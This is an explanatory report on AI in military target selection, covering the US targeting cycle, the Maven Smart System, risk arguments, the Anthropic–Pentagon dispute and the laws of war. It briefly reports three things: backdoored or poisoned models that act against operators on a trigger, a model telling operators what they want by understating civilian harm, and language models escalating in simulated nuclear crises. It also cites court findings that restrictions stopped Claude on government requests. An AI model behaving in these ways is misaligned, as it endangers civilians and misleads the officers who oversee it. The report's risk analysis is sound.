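# AI in Military Target Selection: Assurance, Explanation and Human Judgment

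## How a building becomes a target, and where AI enters

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Armed forces have long used computers for parts of this work. Over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence (AI) programs that pick out vehicles in satellite images, merge intelligence records, rank possible targets and draft text for the officers in charge. Most of these programs are part of AI decision support systems, which analyse data and suggest targets or actions to the people who decide. Israel, Ukraine, China and the United States have built or tried such systems.

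The American procedure is the easiest to follow because much of it is public. The US Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out the rules for most of its steps. This instruction predates the current AI platforms, so it gives a fair picture of how people did the work without them. In an invented example, an enemy force may be assembling attack drones in a long, flat-roofed warehouse on the edge of a town. The warehouse has a loading yard behind it and a clinic across the road.

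### From a sighting to a file

The warehouse first appears in pictures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could watch, and that nobody looked at some of the footage. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Image-recognition software now examines the images first. It draws a yellow box around each truck in the yard, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

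So far the software has found trucks. The next step, identification, is to determine whether the building behind them is a drone workshop, a furniture store or both. A picture of the roof is rarely enough, so analysts look for other evidence, such as intercepted signals, informants' reports and the pattern of arrivals. They used to fetch this from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's main AI programme for this work, has said that gathering the data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysing it. A modern platform shows the same material on one map, but a person or a program still has to make the inference from "trucks at night" to "drone workshop".

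Next, under the Joint Staff standards, analysts enter the warehouse in a central military database with an identifier, a name, coordinates and a code for its function, and they build an electronic target folder around the entry. The folder describes the building, what it does for the enemy, what an attack should achieve, which civilian sites lie nearby and where this information came from. In routine planning, staff need to recheck the annotated images that mark a site's boundaries only every five years, unless a command sets a shorter interval. A warehouse can change tenants several times in that period. In a crisis, staff must recheck the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin.

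Outdated database entries are dangerous with or without AI. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry suggests that one contributed to the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a US platform that generates possible targets by cross-referencing military databases with open sources. Such a process can make an old record look like a new suggestion.

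### Vetting, legal review and the estimate of harm

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The command sends the file to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted signals). Each votes within its own field, and can concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency abstains when it has no expertise or no intelligence on the target, so an abstention does not strengthen the case for targeting the warehouse. The deadline is normally ten working days, or 48 hours for an urgent request. A session should cover about 20 targets so that voters have time to assess them.

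The Joint Staff's sample folder shows the kind of correction vetting is meant to produce. The imagery agency agrees with the file but wants an "unidentified area" on the graphic renamed "recreation area" and counted among the civilian concerns. A commander may skip vetting, although the standards advise against it.

Software can put the evidence in front of the voters faster, but it can also lead people to confuse checking an image label with vetting a target. The American platform lets people validate the labels that AI has put on images, a process CSIS calls quick and straightforward. After an analyst confirms that a box on an image contains a truck, the warehouse still has to be vetted.

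Validation, the operational and legal review, follows vetting. A legal adviser makes a recommendation under the law of war and the force's own rules of engagement. A senior officer then decides whether the warehouse is a valid target. To be valid, it must be a military objective, which is an object that a force may lawfully attack because of its contribution to military action and the advantage the attack would bring. The warehouse is a "candidate" until that decision. If the officer approves it, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the commander sets conditions, such as attacking only at night. The clinic belongs on the no-strike list of protected places, though it can lose its protection if the enemy starts using it for military purposes. Officers validate the target again before a strike because conditions around it change.

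Staffs have kept these lists consistent largely by hand. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes staffs that coordinate air targets on Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, with different versions at different commands. If new information moves the warehouse from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet may still send aircraft to it. A single shared database removes that error, which is probably the strongest safety argument for the software.

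Specialists whom the US military calls weaponeers match the warehouse with a munition. Staff then set the exact point of impact and estimate the harm to civilians. Much of this estimate is geometry. Staff take the radius within which the weapon could do damage and identify the nearest civilian concern inside it by distance and direction. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the tools, including a casualty worksheet and tables of effects radii. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some commentators think AI could improve the estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. Even with correct arithmetic, the estimate can be wrong if the clinic is missing from the map or the people in the yard are customers.

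### Approval, attack and damage assessment

The warehouse now competes with other targets for aircraft. Staff rank the targets by priority, a board approves the list for the commander, and planners turn it into an air tasking order, which schedules a day's flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the standard cycle as 72 hours. It takes that long because every mission needs a weapon load, a crew, refuelling and radio frequencies that don't conflict with those of other missions. Targets that appear suddenly can go through a faster process, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. The two researchers expect scheduling programs like those of parcel companies to cut hours of this planning to minutes, but they doubt that AI can reliably choose the weapons or plan the tactics of a mission.

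Army artillery has gone further by having software send the target data and fire orders to the firing units once a person has approved a target. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the whole sequence in public, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A few mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a detection, moved it into a workflow and brought up options for striking it. Staff had previously moved detections manually across eight or nine systems.

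After the attack, analysts assess the physical damage, the loss of function, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. Platforms now store these assessments alongside the target, and language models may soon help sort the mission reports. A photograph of a collapsed roof is evidence that the bomb worked, but not that anyone was building drones underneath. If staff record only the damage, they will therefore record a mistaken strike as a success.

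### Three kinds of AI

Along this path the word "AI" covers three different sorts of program, and they go wrong in different ways.

Image recognition software takes in video, satellite photographs and radar images and returns a label and a location, often with a confidence score. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses it to look for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and the whole staff sees the results live, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The typical error is a wrong or missing label, especially where the scene differs from the training images. A classifier trained on winter or European scenes may do badly with tanks in a desert, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that it can attach high confidence to a wrong answer. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) recounts that soldiers in the corps saw performance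 fall when the weather changed and had the developers adjust the algorithm. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that one of the corps's generals gave its system a "C" in 2024 and described people standing over the analysts to check what the system had labelled a tank.

Programs that combine and rank data work mainly on records such as locations, intercepts, database entries and the labels from image recognition. They produce a merged file, a list in order of priority or a proposed match between target and weapon. Such a program might connect the trucks in the yard with a phone that once visited a drone unit, and move the warehouse from 400th to 12th on a list. Even if every image has been read correctly, the program may treat an old record as current, merge two buildings into one or mistake a coincidence for a link. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists based on how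 closely a person's habits match those of existing suspects, and a civilian delivery driver's habits might match closely. Ranking also has a less visible effect, because people start at the top of a list and may never consider the doubts about item 300.

Language models take in documents and questions in ordinary English and return text, such as a summary of forty reports on the warehouse or a proposed course of action. They can invent a detail, which specialists call hallucination, or omit an important caveat, and the text still reads smoothly. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, tools that automatically warn an operator of such failures mostly do not exist yet. Their own proposals confine language models to narrow jobs such as preparing versions of documents for allies.

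In a working system, the output of one program becomes the input of another. Suppose image recognition mistakes a crane in a warehouse yard for a missile launcher. The ranking program therefore moves the warehouse up the list. A language model then accurately reports that the site ranks high and that image recognition identified a launcher there. The officer who reads this seems to have three indications, but they all rest on the same false identification.

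### The Maven Smart System

The best-known platform that joins all three is the US military's Maven Smart System. It is part of Project Maven, which began as a team that Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up under Cukor in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. The project's early task was to find objects in surveillance video. Google was a partner until 2018, when it withdrew after protests by its employees. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner and built the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to combine data and manage targets. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including its image-recognition models.

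The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020, without much success. Soldiers and programmers then reworked it in 90-day cycles tied to an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people eventually matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The labour saving is impressive, but the comparison doesn't include an error rate, so it doesn't show whether the smaller cell picked its targets as well as the larger one.

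Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six basic capabilities: managing the battlefield picture, managing targets, planning and carrying out operations, detecting objects with computer vision, helping to release intelligence to allies, and providing generative AI. The version of the software at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel.

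US forces used the platform on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits the platform with helping them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley put the total at 2,000 targets in 96 hours in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. These are all counts of strikes, and they do not show how many of the targets the software proposed or when anyone had last checked the targets, many of which may have been in the database for years.

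The platform's language functions have run on Anthropic's model Claude, which Palantir brought onto classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. Accounts of Claude's role in Iran differ. The Washington Post reported, according to The Decoder, that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of importance. Defense One says that Claude makes no targeting recommendations and is an add-on that serves as a sophisticated interface and helps the other modules run together. Both may be right, since "the system" can mean Maven as a whole, and its detection and fusion functions are older than any language model. But "interface" may understate Claude's role. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help develop courses of action. A program that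 does this influences what an officer considers, even if another module supplies the coordinates.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, when the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

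By 9 March 2026 every US combatant command had licences for the Maven platform, and one was using it in a war. That day Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, a permanent acquisition programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that his memo also moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Feinberg promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, told DefenseScoop that the platform had no formalised training because it was not yet a programme of record.

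### Where decision support ends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Maven falls outside the definition because a person approves each strike. For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the warehouse for a barracks attacks it, unless something intervenes. When a decision support system makes the same mistake, someone must accept the output and act on it before the error causes harm. Decision support also acts earlier, by influencing which buildings people examine, whereas an autonomous weapon operates during the attack.

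The word "support" assumes that these systems help human decision-makers. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term because it is widely used, but they caution that such systems can also diminish the human role they are meant to help. Whether a system supports a human decision or replaces it can also depend on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages each target, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without the operator.

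Suppose a screen shows the warehouse as the top suggestion, with coordinates and a recommended bomb, and an officer approves it in five seconds. This is plausible, because Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour about choosing and dismissing targets. At that rate, one person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty people working in parallel would each have 72 seconds.

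The five-second approval is still decision support by definition, since nothing happens without the click. The value of the click depends on what came before it. If four agencies vetted the file last week, a lawyer reviewed it yesterday and a drone is watching the yard now, the officer is approving a decision that other people made carefully, and five seconds may be enough. If software found the trucks, inferred the workshop, ranked the site and wrote the summary, and everyone along the way accepted its output just as quickly, then no person has judged the warehouse to be a target. Blanchard and Bruun call a human in that position a "passive approver".

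One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask what the officer could have noticed in those five seconds that would have led to a refusal. If there was nothing, removing the officer would not change the outcome, and the arrangement works like an autonomous weapon with a short delay. The categories are still useful, because a required approval can be slowed down, given better information or refused, while a weapon that needs no approval offers none of these chances to intervene. But the label describes how the system is used more than the software itself. Blanchard and Bruun therefore recommend looking at the conditions of use, what the system connects to and who must authorise each step. A former senior defence official raised the same issue about Maven's new status, telling DefenseScoop that commands could in theory begin to run targeting directly from the platform, which until now has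 proposed targets that people then reviewed.

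## Why target selection is ranked among the riskiest uses of AI

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by its severity (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how often it would happen). Here, risk also includes reach (how many people or decisions one fault affects) and reversibility (how far anyone can repair the harm afterwards), because both matter for AI in targeting. A program that proposes buildings for attack could be wrong one time in a thousand and still carry far more risk than a film recommender that is wrong one time in three, since a viewer who gets a bad recommendation can pick another film.

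The case for ranking target selection among the riskiest uses of AI rests mainly on how severe, far-reaching and irreversible its mistakes can be, and on the weakness of the usual ways of catching them. It doesn't rest on a known error rate, because armed forces have published very little about how often their systems are wrong. Each step in the argument is open to objection, and some of the objections are good.

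### Harm without repair or appeal

If an officer approves a strike on the hypothetical warehouse and it is actually a furniture store, the army can apologise and pay for the building, but it can't undo the deaths. Mistakes with any weapon can be just as final, as can failures of car brakes and hospital drug pumps. The bomb makes the mistake irreversible whether or not software chose the target, so irreversibility alone is not enough to rank AI targeting as riskier than other lethal technology.

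Using AI to select targets limits how developers can deal with its mistakes. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) classes military weapon systems as "safety critical", an engineering term for systems whose failure can kill, injure or cause severe damage. The paper contrasts them with commercial software, which companies can release early and correct with later updates. Users of a targeting program can't learn from its errors this way until someone has died. Makers of conventional weapons already test them before use for this reason, but Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, a lawyer, complain that developers of military AI have often skipped such practices.

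The people in the yard also can't contest the decision. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, they can ask why and correct a wrong address. The owner of the warehouse doesn't know that a target folder exists, so can't tell anyone that the supposed drone workshop has been selling furniture since March.

Armies have never relied on appeals from owners, though, because an army that notified every target would find many of them empty. The law instead requires the attacker to check, so the agencies that vet the file and the lawyer who reviews it in a sense stand in for the owner. This answers the complaint about fairness, but if those few people accept a file because the software ranked it highly, nobody else can catch a mistake in it.

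### Shared faults, deception and hidden mistakes

If twenty analysts each misread one file in a hundred, their mistakes will be scattered, and a colleague may notice one that looks out of place. A program that has learned to treat any walled yard with trucks in it as military will mislabel every civilian yard like that in the country at once, and the consistency may even make its labels look more reliable.

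Software's wide reach also helps once someone finds a fault, because one correction repairs it everywhere, while twenty analysts need retraining one by one. Developers made a similar correction for the XVIII Airborne Corps when changes in the weather hurt its image recognition. Wide reach is therefore a disadvantage only while the fault goes unnoticed, so the chance of noticing it is very important.

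Enemies have strong reason to keep faults unnoticed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Pentagon's overseers, lists three ways to attack such a system. An adversary can corrupt the data from which a model learns, feed the system false sensor readings during operations, or tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a chosen trigger appears. Researchers have produced these failures in experiments, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider them plausible in military use, though they do not claim that any have happened in a war.

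Armies used dummy tanks to fool human photo interpreters long before AI. A program that compares pictures with heat and radio signals might be harder to fool than a person with a photograph, but an enemy that finds a trick against one widely used model can repeat it against every unit that uses the model. The enemy usually wants to hide real launchers, not to get civilian buildings bombed, but a decoy draws fire to wherever it stands, which may be next to a clinic. Tests that do not include deliberate deception will therefore make the system look safer than it is.

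Many mistakes may never come to light, since damage assessment can record a wrong strike as a success. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that secrecy and limited access to operational information already make targeting mistakes difficult to investigate. AI adds systems whose workings investigators may be unable to trace. If an army estimates the likelihood of error only from the mistakes it has discovered, its estimate will be low partly because it didn't look for others.

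Bo mentions that audit trails might also help investigators. A platform can record who opened a file, which data it drew on and when someone clicked "approve", whereas a conversation between two analysts leaves no trace. Such a log would show that the officer relied on an image from 2019, but somebody would still have to talk to witnesses or visit the site to find out who was in the building. The difficulty of discovering errors still seems the strongest step in the argument, because undiscovered faults keep repeating and a better log helps only after someone suspects an error.

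### Less time to check

Decision support systems produce recommendations faster than people can verify them independently, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, and time pressure makes this worse. But faster data gathering could also leave analysts far more time for judgment, since gathering once took 97 percent of the time by Drew Cukor's estimate. Speed can also protect civilians directly, as when a new picture of children in the yard reaches the pilot within a minute instead of an hour.

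Faster software can therefore lead to more checking or less, depending on whether commanders use the time it saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. The US campaign against Iran, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, suggests that commanders used at least some of that time to attack more targets, though the count doesn't show how much checking each one received. Software alone won't make commanders use the time for checking, and the pressure in a war is mostly towards more strikes.

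### Human approval, the cost of refusing AI, and nuclear command

Supporters of decision support often reply that a person still decides. In principle, that greatly lowers the likelihood of harm, but the reduction depends on what information the person has. Suppose the software wrongly proposes 100 buildings as targets. If officers reject 90 of them, ten mistaken proposals lead to strikes. If the officers see only the summary that contains the mistake, they might reject two, and 98 would lead to strikes.

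Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it is wrong to presume these systems preserve human judgment, because the software has already chosen which options the officer sees. They also warn that a model could produce the answers its operators want, for example by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An officer has little reason to question a figure that favors the mission. Human approval can therefore lower the risk, but how much depends on the reviewer's time and independent information.

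Another reply is that people working without AI also bomb the wrong buildings, and that a commander who refuses a useful tool may kill civilians whom the tool would have saved. Assaad and Dorsey accept that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes if militaries constrain it properly, but they read the reports from Gaza as evidence of the opposite so far. Bo notes that current platforms can flag old data and prompt staff to look at newer images. These functions would help staff who are working from a file last checked five years ago.

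The argument that AI might save lives is serious, and it means that "no AI" can't be assumed to be the safe choice. But it is much stronger for some uses than for others. If a program that checks an approved target list for schools and clinics raises a false alarm, an analyst loses ten minutes or a strike on a real target is delayed. A false alarm from a program that searches a city for new targets puts an innocent building into the process that leads to an attack. The checking program can still do harm if staff treat the absence of an alarm as proof that no school is there, but its ordinary errors are mostly on the side of caution. Saving lives is therefore a good reason to use AI to check targets, and a weaker reason to let it propose hundreds of them.

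Target selection is best described as *among* the riskiest uses of AI, because nuclear command is riskier in severity and reach. A strike on a wrongly approved warehouse may kill dozens of people, while a wrongly launched nuclear missile could kill millions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which language models, placed in simulated nuclear crises with little time, were markedly prone to escalate. Target selection differs from nuclear command mainly in likelihood. The United States and China said in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and governments treat any step away from that as exceptional. But AI-assisted targeting is already routine, and a busy command may go through hundreds of cases in a day.

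### Who ranks it this way

The ranking comes from researchers and advocates, not from an official scale. Assaad and Dorsey treat decision support systems as AI-enabled weapon systems, and therefore as safety critical. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems have escaped scrutiny because they influence the use of force without carrying it out. Neither pair measures how the risk of targeting compares with that of every other use of AI.

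The best-known official scale of AI risk is the European Union's AI Act. It bans some practices, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for others and leaves most alone. The high-risk group includes programs that sort job applicants, score exams or assess whether someone can repay a loan. A program that sorts buildings for attack falls into none of these groups because the Act excludes defence, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells the same product to a police force must still comply for that use.

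EU lawmakers gave two reasons in the Act's preamble for excluding military AI: national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Neither reason implies that military AI is safe. Because of the exclusion, the Act does not classify target selection as "high-risk" in its legal sense. One can only argue by comparison that, if hiring software needs testing, records and human oversight, targeting software needs them at least as much.

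American rules leave a similar gap. An April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It requires agencies to test such systems in advance and assess their effects. A recommendation to bomb a building would easily meet the definition, but the memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites the statutory definition of those systems, which includes systems for intelligence activities and for the command and control of forces. A targeting platform such as Maven fits this definition because it is used for both.

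In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a separate framework for national security agencies. It barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people, which came close to officially calling this use especially dangerous. It is uncertain how much of that framework still guides agencies under President Trump. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that recommends targets.

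In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made legality, rather than risk, the limit on how his department could use companies' AI. He promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" in a memo, and told officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a company can't forbid a lawful use that it considers too dangerous for its model.

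### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already negotiating over that clause. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another military platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

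On 26 February 2026, a day before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the military on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. In the statement, he objected to domestic surveillance mostly on grounds of liberty and gaps in the law. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he had also argued in emails to the Pentagon, based on Claude's training and testing, that the model was not safe for that use. Anthropic feared that Claude might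 collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Neither limit covers the target selection that Maven supports. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses for which the company was proud to supply Claude, and he called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic therefore can't be counted among those who think AI is too unreliable to suggest targets to an officer. But its position depends heavily on the officer, because a model that makes too many mistakes to select and attack a warehouse alone will make some of the same mistakes when it recommends the warehouse. Any added safety has to come from the officer's review.

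The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding how it could use AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. After the company refused his terms, he publicly accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was about whether Anthropic could forbid a use, rather than about a planned weapon.

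The Pentagon's side also has a practical argument, which is that a commander needs to know a tool will work in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared in court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Having to call a company before a strike would be a problem for an officer, but it is a reason to settle the limits clearly in advance or to choose another supplier,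 and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The court found it undisputed that the company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the two limits existed only as contract terms.

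The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. For the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers anyone who "manipulates" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic can't alter a model once it is installed, but it shapes each new version through training, and Katsas wrote that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions.

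Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also considered the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail. This is a real risk because soldiers can die when a model stops. It is the opposite of the risk Amodei described, in which a model carries on wrongly and civilians die. The evidence for it was mixed. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the national security one. The appeals court did not decide how reliable AI must be for weapons, and left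 the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal.

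Without waiting for the courts, the military had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, Constantin reports. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a plan to finish within weeks. Changing the supplier removes the two contractual limits but does little to make the AI more reliable. Michael had warned in his memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could contain hidden biases, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Those warnings therefore apply just as much to the models that replace it.

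## What the law requires a commander to know before a strike

International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, requires the people who plan and order an attack to check the target, whichever company supplies the AI model. Most of the rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rules for attackers are in Articles 48 to 57, and the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library publishes the text online. They apply in the same way whether a computer suggests the target or a scout reports it.

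### The rules for the attacker

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, armies must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only the military ones. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Unlike a tank, a warehouse isn't military by nature. It usually becomes a military objective because the enemy keeps weapons there now (its use) or is going to (its purpose). If the enemy removed the weapons last month and won't bring more, the warehouse is a civilian object again.

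Article 50 of the treaty requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, houses and schools. Warehouses are not among the examples, though most hold only civilian goods. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object.

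The proportionality rule applies once the attacker has established that the target is military. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Bombing an arms store may therefore be unlawful while the clinic across the road is full of patients. But an attack isn't unlawful merely because the attacker expects some civilians to die.

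Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. These duties cover the staff officer who runs the software as well as the general who signs the order. An enemy that hides rockets among civilians breaks the law, but under Article 51 the attacker's duties still apply.

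### Custom and the American reading

According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either. Most of these rules still bind all three as customary international law, which is general practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, lists the duty to take precautions as Rule 15 in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the United States generally accepts the treaty's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law.

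The presumption of civilian status was the main exception. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon wrote that customary law contained no such presumption. The Pentagon worried, among other things, that enemies would exploit the rule by mixing with civilians, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recall in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts on Articles of War, a West Point law blog. Critics thought the Pentagon had got the law wrong, and Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* set out their case.

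The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023, when it revised its manual to say that commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. US forces may still attack despite "some doubt" if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Michael Schmitt, one of the earlier critics, supports allowing attacks despite some doubt, arguing in a post for Articles of War that the treaty's drafters never intended every doubt to prevent an attack. Britain, which has ratified the treaty, gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". The American reading is therefore now fairly close to that of its allies, although the United States still objects to stricter interpretations of Article 50.

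A commander must start from the presumption that a warehouse is civilian. If the target folder contains no evidence to the contrary, the commander must treat the warehouse as civilian, and nobody has to prove that it has a civilian use.

### The reasonable commander

Courts and military lawyers judge a decision by asking whether a reasonable commander could have made it in the same circumstances with the same information. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied this kind of test to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The judges decided whether an attack was proportionate by considering what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected.

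The test excludes hindsight, and this can help or hurt the commander. A strike on a warehouse that turns out to hold furniture may be lawful if careful checks all indicated that it held weapons. A commander who orders a strike without checking has broken the duty to verify, even if the target turns out to be an arms store.

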